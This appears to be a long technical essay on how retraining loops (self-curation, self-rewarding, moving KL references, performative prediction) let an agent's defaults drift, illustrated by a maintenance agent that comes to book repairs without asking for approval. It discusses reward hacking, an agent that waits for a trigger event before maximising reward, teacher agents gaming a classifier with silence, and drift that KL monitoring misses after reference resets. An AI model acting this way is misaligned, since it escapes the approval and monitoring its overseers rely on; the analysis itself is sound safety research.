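Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^reward rises every round until only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. In the large-K case, t rounds of curation give the same policy as maximising the reward with a KL penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the initial model. So a company that only imitates its curated record is in effect optimising a reward, with a penalty that weakens each round. The proofs assume unlimited data, a model that can represent any distribution, and preferences that don't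 change.

Another experiment tested a filter that had no intended preference between kinds of output. An image model trained on ten classes of images generated 50,000 images per round, and a simulated curator kept 2,500 of them, favouring images that a separate classifier could label confidently, whatever the label. The classes began with roughly equal shares, but the shares became steadily more unequal over the rounds because some classes were easier for the classifier to label. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the shares stayed roughly equal.

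The amount of outside data needed to limit the drift depends on r. Suppose experienced caretakers' cases, with 3% unapproved bookings, enter the record without passing through the filter. If these cases make up less than 1 − 1/r of each new record, or about 17% when r is 1.2, selection raises the rate of unapproved bookings faster than they lower it while such bookings are rare. At that value of r, with a 10% share of outside cases, the default climbs until it settles near 44% unapproved bookings. It settles near 10% with a 20% share, and at 3.7% when outside cases make up half the record. A 10% share was enough to remove any error when the loop had no selection, so a company that chose its share on that basis would add too little outside data.

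This agrees with Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), who find in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that curation alone lets whichever output has an early advantage take over, while enough reference data leads to the same outcome from any starting point. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not protect the model when attackers did some of the curating. With four outputs to choose from, Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee that the model stays close to the reference requires curated data to be less than a quarter of the total.

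### When the model scores itself

A model can also score its own responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that this can help, even though the model can't create information it doesn't have, because judging a response is often easier than producing one. They use the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards the responses it already rates most highly. In the simplest version, the rating is the probability the model gives to the whole response. The model writes N responses, the system keeps the most likely one, and fine-tuning makes the model produce such responses directly.

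The proof that this works mainly assumes that the network can represent the filtered behaviour and that the original model already gives its likeliest response a reasonable probability. The number of samples needed grows as that probability falls, so a model that typically gives its likeliest response a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs about ten times as many samples as one that gives it 1 in 100. In the worst case, no method that only samples and scores responses can avoid this growth. Deliberate exploration can need fewer samples when the set of possible models has enough structure.

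In experiments on seven models and several reasoning tasks, picking the most likely of 50 responses always beat a single random response. Training one small model on such picks raised its accuracy relative to greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at each step, by 19% on competition mathematics but only 1.8% on school mathematics. Picking by likelihood sometimes gave worse results as the number of responses to choose from grew, either because the model was poor at the task or because short answers are more likely and leave out the reasoning.

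When an agent chooses between two actions, sharpening makes the more likely one even more likely. If each action counts as one response and the system keeps the likelier of two samples, the maintenance agent's record contains a booking only when both samples are bookings, or 0.09% of the time, so the agent almost never books on its own after retraining. For a type of request where it books 51% of the time, the same procedure makes it book 76% of the time after one round. A 2-point lead is enough to turn a near tie between incomparable options, where a default matters most, into a firm habit.

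*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examined a popular variant that samples several answers and rewards those that agree with the majority. Fully optimising this reward with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β), and each actual training step moves the odds part of the way there. At first, a small model trained this way on mathematics matched one trained with correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while its self-assigned reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, accuracy still declined at around 1,000 steps.

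The team also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding its confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. But training on a problem the model got wrong could improve its answers to other problems, where its confidence was more justified.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of self-rewarding rounds. In their bound for a single round, a model fails if it gives its own favourite response a probability of at most one half, so a model that is confidently wrong counts as a success. The theorem therefore explains how a model becomes decisive, but not whether its decisions are good. Although it seems to contradict He and colleagues' experiments, those experiments show what happens when the decisions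 are bad.

Stability also depends on the number of training problems. In He and colleagues' experiments, training stayed stable on 128 problems or fewer and consistently failed on 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to parameters that the problems share. With more problems, each receives a smaller part of the training signal, so its answer takes longer to settle. A parameter that pushes every answer the same way receives the signal from all of them, and the slower settling gives it more time to overturn undecided answers. When Ding removed this shared direction from a small network, the collapse disappeared, and it returned when he restored the direction. However, his advance predictions for particular runs did no better than predicting collapse every time.

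"Book without asking" could be a shared direction of this kind across types of maintenance request. In Ding's simplest model, with two answers and three samples per problem, a shared push grows only while the leading answer has a probability below about 79%. A firm habit of asking about gas should therefore resist the push, but a wavering habit of asking about radiators might not. This extrapolates from a simple model, and Ding warns that a network's resistance can erode during training.

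### The hot stove effect

The filters above change how often an action appears in the record. Selection can also leave out the results of actions that the agent no longer takes, which usually shifts the agent's behaviour in the opposite direction.

Suppose the agent does learn from outcomes, and 2% of its unapproved bookings for dripping taps lead to mistakes. Booking without approval is worthwhile at that rate, since the break-even point is 4.8%. But if the agent tries it 20 times, there is a 33% chance of at least one mistake. The observed rate would then be 5% or more, and an agent that relies on this figure would stop booking without approval. Its estimate would stay too high because it would have no new unapproved bookings to correct it. An agent that sees no mistakes in its first 20 tries carries on and learns the true rate.

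Someone who wrongly thinks an option is bad avoids it, and so never gets the information that would correct the belief (Rich and Gureckis, 2015, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*). Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect and proposed it as an explanation for behaviour that people usually attribute to a dislike of risk or change. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell) extends the result to learners who choose a disliked option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Bad luck still affects their beliefs for longer than good luck does, because it reduces the number of later trials.

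The hot stove effect makes the maintenance agent more likely to ask, whereas a filter for quickly closed requests makes it more likely to book. A company might have both, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, because the filter affects every type of request that passes through it, while the hot stove effect occurs where early results were bad and is strongest where there have been few trials.

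### Correcting a selective record

The obvious remedy is to record what the filter discards, along with actions the agent considered or proposed but didn't take. Some of this information is easy for the maintenance agent to collect. When it asks whether to book a plumber, the answer often shows whether booking without asking would have been a mistake. If the record includes answers such as "yes, go ahead" or "no, we're replacing the boiler", the agent keeps learning about bookings it didn't make, which weakens the hot stove effect.

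Rejected attempts can also be useful in training. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes V-STaR, a successor to STaR that uses incorrect solutions as well as correct ones, and reports gains of 4% to 17% in test accuracy. However, storing rejected attempts has no effect if developers then train the agent to imitate only the cases that passed. Nobody can record the outcome of an action that was never taken unless someone is in a position to know it. A staff member who approves a booking is predicting how it will turn out, and may be wrong.

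A second approach, which statisticians call inverse probability weighting, is to weight each record by 1 divided by its probability of being kept. In the opening example, each of the 27 surviving bookings counts as 1/0.90 and each of the 728 questions as 1/0.75. The totals return to 30 and about 970, and the default stays at 3%.

Weighting requires the company to know how likely the filter is to keep each kind of action. If it believes that the filter keeps 80% of questions when the true figure is 75%, r falls only from 1.2 to 1.07, and proceeding alone still passes half, in the 54th round instead of the 20th. The weights also become erratic when the probabilities are small. If the filter kept only 10% of the bookings, three records would represent 30 cases, and one record more or less would move the default by a percentage point. Weighting cannot restore an action that the system never keeps.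 Full weighting also undoes deliberate quality filtering along with the accidental kind. A company that wants to drop badly handled cases can filter questions and bookings separately and then restore their original proportions, but this keeps the balance between them fixed even when the evidence supports a change.

The company could collect the missing outcomes through deliberate trials, having the agent book alone in a random 1% of tap repairs where a mistake would cost little. Ruling out the break-even mistake rate of 4.8% with 95% confidence takes 62 trials if none goes wrong and nearly 100 if one does, so with 1,000 tap repairs per round, the company would wait six rounds or more. It shouldn't run fewer trials after bad results, since that would bring back the bias Denrell describes. It must also mark them as trials in the training record. Otherwise the agent's next default includes them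 as ordinary behaviour, the new trials add to that, and the share of repairs the agent books alone rises by about a percentage point every round.

Exploration can keep an action available without making it the preferred one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves this for majority-style rewards combined with exploration that treats all answers alike. Such exploration preserves the order of the answers' probabilities, so a correct minority answer can remain available but can't become the most likely. With ten possible answers and a reward for agreement, the paper's model always collapses onto one answer when the weight on exploration is below 0.1, and never does above about 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on how dominant the leading answer already is, so preventing collapse takes the least exploration early on.

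A small mathematics model trained with a bonus for rare answers got more problems right at least once in 32 attempts, but fewer on a single attempt. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) reports no such trade-off for a reward that combines majority agreement with novelty. On a mathematics competition that the model hadn't trained on, single-attempt accuracy was 17.1%, compared with 4.6% under majority reward alone, and success within 16 attempts was 42.0%, compared with 18.5%. Whether encouraging variety lowers single-attempt accuracy therefore seems to depend on how the training rewards it.

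Training methods can explore freely on mathematics exercises because a wrong answer does no harm. But a company can't have its agent ignore 1% of gas smells to find out what happens. Evidence about such actions has to come from simulations, past accidents or people's judgement, and each source has its own rules about what gets recorded.

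## Training against a reference policy that is itself updated

As well as using imitation, many developers train an agent to earn reward and penalise it for departing from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the agent. This penalty should anchor the agent's behaviour, but it can only do so while the reference stays fixed.

### Fixed and moving references

The training objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

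E_π[r(a)] − τ KL(π‖β).

Here π is the policy in training, β is the reference policy, r(a) is the reward for action a, and τ sets how heavily departures count. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(a) = β(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training therefore takes the reference's probabilities and tilts them towards rewarded actions. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive the same form for agents that take several steps. In that case, r(a) becomes the reward the agent can expect later, less the penalties it will pay on the way.

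Suppose the reward for booking a repair without asking exceeds the reward for asking by 0.5τ. The odds that the maintenance agent books without asking then rise by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises the probability from 3% to 4.9%. If the original policy remains the reference, every round of training has this same target, so the probability stays at 4.9% once it gets there.

If the developers make the latest policy the new reference after every round, the second round starts from 4.9% and multiplies the odds by 1.65 again, as a filter does when acting on a fresh record each time. After seven rounds, the agent books alone in more than half of cases.

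| Reference in each round | After 1 round | After 3 | After 7 | After 10 | After 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original policy | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| The previous round's policy | 4.9% | 12.2% | 50.6% | 82.1% | 97.1% |
| Both, each with weight τ | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

Each round has the same effect on the odds, and none takes the policy more than about 0.031 nats from its current reference (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). But the KL divergences of successive rounds can sum to less than the divergence between the first policy and the last. Over the first seven rounds they sum to 0.12 nats, while the resulting policy is 1.10 nats from the original. Under a fixed reference, that change would incur a penalty of 1.10τ for a gain in reward of 0.24τ, so training would never make it. With resets, the penalties for the same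 change total only 0.12τ.

As with repeated curation, t rounds with resets give the same policy as a single round with a fixed reference and a weaker penalty, τ/t. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same point in general terms: a fixed reference defines one target, and each refresh tilts the target further towards reward. With resets, a policy is stable only if all the actions it still takes earn the same reward. The weight τ affects how many rounds training takes to reach a stable policy, but not which policy it reaches.

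This is desirable if the reward is right. But suppose the company rewards fast closure, its figures omit mistakes that staff discover weeks later, and asking is actually slightly better. A fixed reference limits the damage to about 19 extra unapproved bookings per 1,000 requests, whereas a moving one sets no limit.

Resets also allow chance errors in the reward to accumulate. Suppose asking and booking are equally good, but each round's reward estimate is independently off by about 0.5τ in either direction. With a fixed reference, each round's error replaces the previous one, whereas with resets the errors add up as a random walk. After 25 rounds with resets, the odds of asking rather than booking have typically risen or fallen by a factor of 12. An agent that initially chose one of these actions 3% of the time could easily end up choosing it 27% or 0.3% of the time.

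The last row of the table is a compromise that uses two penalties. The penalty for diverging from the latest policy keeps each step small, and the penalty for diverging from the original policy determines where the steps end. As the policy settles, its divergence from its predecessor shrinks to zero, so only the penalty for diverging from the original still affects the result.

### Why developers move the reference

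The reference policy usually stays fixed during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as a frozen policy, typically a snapshot that developers take after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning.

Earlier researchers trained the reference policy alongside the agent. Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, call it a default policy and give it less information than the agent has, so that it learns behaviour that is useful across many situations. Without this restriction, the default would copy the agent and the KL penalty would vanish, because the default that minimises the penalty for any given agent is the agent's own policy.

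A restricted default can't copy the agent exactly, but it can learn the agent's average behaviour, which lets a habit spread from one kind of request to others. Suppose the maintenance agent's default can't see what kind of repair a tenant wants. Tap repairs make up a tenth of requests, and the reward leads the agent to book 60% of them without asking, while it still books only 3% of everything else that way. The best-fitting default now books 8.7% of all requests without asking, including reports of a gas smell. Wherever the reward is neutral between asking and booking, the agent follows the default up to 8.7%. Tap repairs raise the average again in the next round. Unless the reward favours asking somewhere, the average keeps rising, and over enough rounds the agent comes to book every kind of repair without asking.

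According to Xiong and colleagues, training has a different target depending on whether the reference is fixed or moving. If the reference remains the initial policy, the target is the best policy within a limited distance of it. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, only the size of each step is limited, and training in effect optimises the reward alone.

They compared the two arrangements on language models that solve mathematics problems using a Python interpreter. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, they ran three rounds of training in which the model generated solutions and learned to prefer correct ones. With the same penalty weight, the two arrangements gave different results on a set of school problems (GSM8K) and a harder set (MATH).

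| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Three rounds, fixed reference | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Three rounds, updated reference | 83.9% | 51.2% |

Updating the reference roughly tripled the gain on GSM8K and more than doubled it on MATH. But three updates are in theory equivalent to keeping the reference fixed and using a third of the penalty weight, and Xiong and colleagues report no run with a fixed reference and a weaker penalty. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether the benefit came from updating the reference or from weakening the penalty.

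Liu and colleagues' ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement-learning runs, made resets better known. They found that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could dominate the training objective and slow the model's progress, so they reset the reference from time to time, when the reward stopped rising. In the maintenance example, the penalty would "dominate" at 4.9%, where it exactly balances the reward. That could be called stagnation or a working safeguard, depending on how far one trusts the reward.

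### The case for resets

Resets weaken the penalty, but developers could do that by lowering τ and keeping the reference fixed. Two recent papers argue that resets also improve the path training takes.

In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that such exploits tend to be sharp maxima, where a small change in the model would lose much of the reward, while honest solutions tend to be flat. In their experiments, each reset of the reference policy produced a spike in the training gradient. If training continued well after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, the model settled in a flatter region, and the reward model scored its outputs more accurately. The next reset then started from this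 better position.

To test this, they trained small models to summarise Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model in place of the true preferences, to measure how well the training reward matched those preferences. The figures below are the shares of comparisons in which this larger model scored the trained model's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
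|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues also compared resets with a fixed penalty at different weights, which Xiong and colleagues had not done. On the smaller Pythia model, no weight matched the result with resets. The formula with τ/t describes the best possible policy, which some training methods don't reach in practice.

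The advantage did not carry over to their second task, general instruction-following, where resets did slightly better than a fixed reference on one of three model sizes and worse on the other two (49.2% against 52.8% for the largest). Penalising the size of the gradient directly, with no reference, did best on all three. Their proof linking flatness to an accurate reward assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and a true reward that changes only gradually between similar actions. They acknowledge that language models don't fit the first assumption and that reasoning tasks may not fit the second. They also warn that the method may favour a maximum that is flat but wrong. A reward that leaves out mistakes discovered late could easily create such a maximum, because it would overrate every kind of unapproved booking by about the same amount.

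The second argument comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They define a model's coverage as the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best possible response. If it gives such responses a probability of 1/6, its coverage is 6, and lower is better. They prove that training can be extremely slow even when it starts from a model with good coverage, which already produces what the reward favours.

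The proof uses a problem with a single prompt, where the starting model has a coverage of at most 6. Ordinary gradient training raises the average reward at every step, but in the first phase the probability of the best response falls until it is exponentially small. The model then receives almost no signal about that response, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty must be weak for the model to come close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty has little effect until the probability of the best response is almost zero.

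Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in each round, which keeps the policy where the gradient is informative, while still letting the policy move far over many rounds. If every round reached its target exactly, the shortfall in reward after t rounds would be at most τ log(C)/t, where C is the starting coverage. In a simulation of a similar problem, coverage kept improving with a reset every 100 steps, while training against the fixed reference plateaued for a long time.

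The theorem for imperfect rounds requires each round to end very close to its target. For rewards between 0 and 1, a starting coverage of 6 and τ = 1, coming within 0.01 of the maximum takes 249 rounds, and each must end within about 6 billionths of a nat of its target. If they do, then for at least 80% of prompts, every intermediate policy produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. The tolerance is a sufficient condition, so training may well succeed without meeting it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also prove that variants of common algorithms need only a moderate number of steps, but the proof covers a simplified model that learns weights on top of frozen features, with a reward that is linear in those features.

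### Good performance and a preserved default

These results are good evidence for using resets when the reward is reliable and the aim is to raise it, but they provide little evidence about whether a model keeps its earlier habits. The theory of coverage defines a "best" response as one with the highest measured reward. If that reward favours booking alone, the maintenance agent starts with a coverage of 33 for booking, and successful training with resets brings it to 1. The agent stops asking, even though the guarantee applies to the rewarded action throughout.

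Xiong and colleagues note that a stronger pull towards the initial model helps prevent forgetting on tasks outside the training set, while moving away from it improves results within that set. They suspect that updating the reference policy worked well in their case because an answer key makes the reward for mathematics more accurate than the reward for chat, and because correct solutions are a small part of what a model might write, so variety matters less.

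Variety declined quickly in their runs. To counter this, they drew 10 of every 30 training solutions from the previous round's model. Without that mixture, the final score on MATH was 49.5% instead of 51.2%. When they gave each model more than 16 attempts per problem, the trained models solved about as many problems as the untrained one. The training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

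An accuracy score doesn't measure whether an agent still asks before it books. Most of the housing company's unapproved bookings turn out well, so an agent that stopped asking might even score better for some months. To find out whether the agent still asks by default, the company has to test for that separately, using the same set of requests after each round.

Resets also make the KL figure less useful for monitoring, because it then measures the distance from the latest reference rather than from the original model. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a manual based on training runs with one or a few graphics processors, suggests stopping a run or rolling it back if the KL figure jumps while scores on held-out tests fall. With resets, drift may never trigger this rule. In the maintenance example, the KL figure would stay below 0.032 nats in every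 round while the share of unapproved bookings rose from 3% to 97%. Measured against a frozen copy of the original policy, kept only for this purpose, it would be 1.10 nats after the seventh round.

Even a fixed reference policy may restrain the model less than the weight on the KL penalty suggests. Verma reports that the usual way of adding this penalty in GRPO, a popular training algorithm, gives a biased gradient and so barely restrains the model. The manual recommends subtracting the penalty from the reward instead.

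A fixed reference limits warranted learning as much as drift. If the company replaces its boilers and booking alone really is better by 0.5τ, the agent stays at 4.9% however much evidence it collects. The company could then lower τ, or adopt a new reference after checking how far it lies from the original. Adopting a new reference would still move it, but only after someone had reviewed the change, rather than as a routine step in every round.

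### When the original reference is only an imitation

So far, we have assumed that the original reference policy is worth staying close to. If it only imitates trustworthy people, the penalty can fail even if nobody ever updates the policy. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on this concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computer program that might describe the caretakers' behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards those inconsistent with the record.

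Suppose one program describes caretakers who always ask before shutting off a building's water. A second describes caretakers who do the same until the staff telephone line first fails, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. If the line has never failed, both programs fit the record equally well, and the imitator can prefer the first only because it is shorter. The second needs extra code to recognise the failure, define reward and search for ways to get it, but that code may be quite short.

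If the extra code takes 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent that imitates would be unlikely to act on it, but an agent that seeks reward can wait for the line to fail and then deliberately follow the second program. The agent incurs a penalty of about 14 nats once. Continuing adds no further penalty, because the imitator's predictions then match the agent's actions. The bound doesn't depend on how careful the caretakers were or how long the behaviour lasts.

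More data helps very little, because it rules out only those programs whose triggering event has already occurred, and simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also find no better measure of distance. With total variation, which compares the probabilities directly, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect.

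The experiment tested part of this argument. It used Mixtral, a large language model trained without reinforcement learning, as both the frozen reference and the simulated student, and trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation with that student. The agent earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive, and its total divergence from the reference was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

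The agents, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then replied with silence too, which the classifier scored as neutral, and this was evidently safer than risking a negative reply. The first few empty lines used most of the KL budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also changed its line spacing to fit more replies into each conversation. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the untrained model's conversations better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

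A divergence budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the reference would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just said, for example, that they didn't want to be a bother. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the model of human teachers while moving well away from how human teachers behave. In longer conversations, silence was no rarer with the same total budget, and it became more frequent with 20 nats. They therefore advise developers to look at the total divergence over an episode rather than the average per word, which falls as the conversation gets longer even if the behaviour doesn't improve.

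The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem. The proof requires a behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator either, and in the 2025 version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues still describe the systems of the time as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. They did show that an agent can turn a small allowance for unlikely behaviour into a lasting change, with one frozen reference and no retraining loop.

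### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues sum up the usual penalty as "don't do anything I wouldn't do". When the reference is a Bayesian imitator, the penalty rules out only actions that the imitator predicts with certainty the person would never take, so the agent can exploit any uncertainty in those predictions. Their alternative, "don't do anything I mightn't do", also rules out actions that the person might never take.

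The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose three plausible models of a caretaker put the chance of booking alone at 3%, 1% and 0%, and the chance of asking at 97%, 99% and 100%. The imitator then gives booking alone 0% and asking 97%. In the remaining 3% of cases, it takes no action and calls in the caretaker to decide.

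If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the caretaker would. Any policy therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the caretaker, so a policy within a given limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the caretaker. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the caretaker would never take, so no finite limit allows that action. If the threshold for dropping models is low enough, the true model stays among the plausible ones with high probability. But a low threshold also keeps more models, which leads to more disagreement and more calls for help. In theory these calls become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

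Nobody can yet compute such an imitator, so developers would have to approximate it. An ensemble of separately trained models might work, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic, because every model in it might miss the same possibility. They also accept that an agent tied to human behaviour in this way may never reach the highest levels of performance. The company would also have to keep caretakers available to answer.

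The guarantee also depends on an accurate record of who took each action, because it protects the policy of whoever supplied the demonstrations. If the company adds the agent's own bookings to the file as if they were the caretakers', the plausible models come to describe a mixture of caretaker and agent, so the "I" in "I mightn't do" increasingly refers to the agent.

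## When people and surroundings adapt to the agent

Keeping the agent's own bookings out of the caretakers' file solves only part of this problem, because the people who supply the record can adapt to the agent.

Suppose the housing company stops training the agent on its own actions. Instead, staff review each finished request and mark whether the agent needed to ask a question, and the developers fit the next default to those marks. If staff mark 5% of requests as needing no question, the next default proceeds without asking in 5% of cases. This brings human judgement into every round, but staff judge partly by what they are used to. Once the agent has booked many radiator repairs without asking, they start to see questions about radiators as unnecessary.

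Let θ be the share of requests in which the agent proceeds alone. Suppose staff would mark a share s of requests as needing no question if the agent always asked, and each percentage point of θ raises that share by b points. They then mark a share s + bθ, which becomes the new θ after retraining. With s = 2% and b = 0.9, an agent that starts at 3% moves to 4.7%, then to 6.2%, and eventually approaches 20%. With b = 0.5, it settles at 4%. As long as b is between −1 and 1, the long-run share is s/(1 − b).

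These values are invented, but people do adapt to models. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions on the topic they write about. Feedback can also be negative. When the agent proceeds alone more often, staff who dislike surprises might mark more requests as needing a question. The default would then overshoot in one direction and then the other before settling.

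At 20%, the agent makes 200 bookings per 1,000 requests without anyone seeing them first. The worrying interpretation is that staff would have let the agent skip the question for only 20 of those requests if it had always asked, and the other 180 are due to habit. But tenants may instead have learned to describe faults more fully because they know the agent acts on what they write. Fewer requests would then need a question, and the higher share would be warranted. The same equation fits both cases, so the company needs evidence other than the marks, such as how many unapproved bookings later turn out to be mistakes.

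### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that people produce after the developers deploy a model with parameters θ. Retraining, which they call repeated risk minimisation, follows the rule

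θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θₜ).

A stable point is a model that this rule leaves unchanged.

The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that a published economic forecast invalidates itself. In the 1950s, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast comes true even after publication. The same argument applies to the maintenance agent. If the share that staff mark is plotted against the agent's share, with both running from 0 to 100%, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must cross the diagonal. The crossing is a stable point, though the argument doesn't show whether retraining would reach it.

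For that, Perdomo and colleagues need to limit how strongly people respond. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. In the maintenance example, ε is the size of b.

Their theorem also requires the loss to be γ-strongly convex and β-smooth. Strongly convex means that the loss curves upwards in θ at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. Smooth means that its gradient, the slope with respect to θ, changes by at most β per unit change in the data or in θ. If ε < γ/β, retraining then converges to a single stable point from any start, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error (y − θ)², β and γ are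 equal, so the maintenance agent's default converges if b is between −1 and 1.

The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models, θ and θ′. Call the retrained models G(θ) and G(θ′).

1. By sensitivity, the two sets of data differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.
2. By smoothness, switching from one set to the other changes the gradient at any given point by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
3. At G(θ′), the gradient on its own training data is zero (leaving aside limits on the allowed values of θ). On the other set, it is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
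4. By strong convexity, the gradient at a distance d from a minimum is at least γd. So G(θ′) lies within (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ of G(θ).

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining any two models brings them closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one stable point and that repeated retraining approaches it from any starting model. With b = 0.9, the default's distance from 20% shrinks by a tenth each round. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that no faster rate can be guaranteed when retraining uses only the latest data.

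Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any one condition is missing. Without strong convexity, even very weak feedback can make retraining jump between extremes. Suppose the company's loss counts how often the agent's action disagrees with the staff's mark. On average, this loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit is always to proceed or always to ask, whichever most marks favour. If s is 55% and b is −0.1, staff mark 55% of cases as "proceed" when the agent always asks and 45% when it always proceeds, so the agent switches sides every round.

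A loss that isn't smooth can have a sharp kink, and Perdomo and colleagues construct such a loss for which retraining alternates between two fixed values, however weak the feedback is. Their counterexample for feedback that is too strong has the same form as the maintenance equation. With s = 2% and b = 1, the agent's share grows by 2 percentage points a round, so it goes from 3% to 100% in 49 rounds.

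Khorsandi and colleagues prove that mixing data from earlier rounds into training does not move the stable points, so keeping old records does not change where the default ends up. They also find, under a different measure of sensitivity, that averaging the last two rounds extends the convergence guarantee to feedback about 15% stronger. If the housing company adds each batch of marks to a growing pool, with b = 0.9, the default is 6.1% after 10 rounds and 11.1% after 1,000, and is still rising towards 20%.

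### Stable points and optimal points

A stable model is the best fit to the data it brings about. A different model might have a lower loss on its own resulting data, and the model with the lowest such loss is called performatively optimal. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the underlying bias is μ and the strength of the feedback is ε, the stable forecast differs from 50% by μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2ε). For μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the forecasts are about 63% and 70%. The optimal forecast is more extreme because it moves the coin's probability further from 50%, which makes the coin easier to predict.

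In the maintenance example, let a mark be 1 if the request needed no question and 0 if it did, and let the loss be the average squared difference between θ and the marks. At the stable point of 20%, the loss is 0.16. If the agent always asked, staff would mark only 2% of requests as needing no question, and the loss would fall to its lowest possible value, 0.02. But if s were 6% instead of 2%, the loss would be lowest when the agent always proceeded alone, because staff would then mark 96% of requests as needing no question. The optimal agent is the one that makes its staff most predictable, so the company shouldn't aim for it either, unless the loss measures what the company cares about.

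Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the loss. "Learning" fits the current data better, while "steering" moves people towards data that are easier to fit. Their "steering" is broader than the sense introduced earlier because it includes shifts that a company plans itself. If the agent went from 20% to always asking, the loss would first rise from 0.16 to 0.20, because staff would still be marking a fifth of requests. It would fall to 0.02 only after they had adapted. Ordinary retraining would never make this change because it compares candidates on the current marks.

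Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never contradict the model, even if another model would do much better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can check that a model is stable by retraining it once on its own data, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative. An agent's default that has stopped changing may therefore look well supported only because its surroundings have adapted to it.

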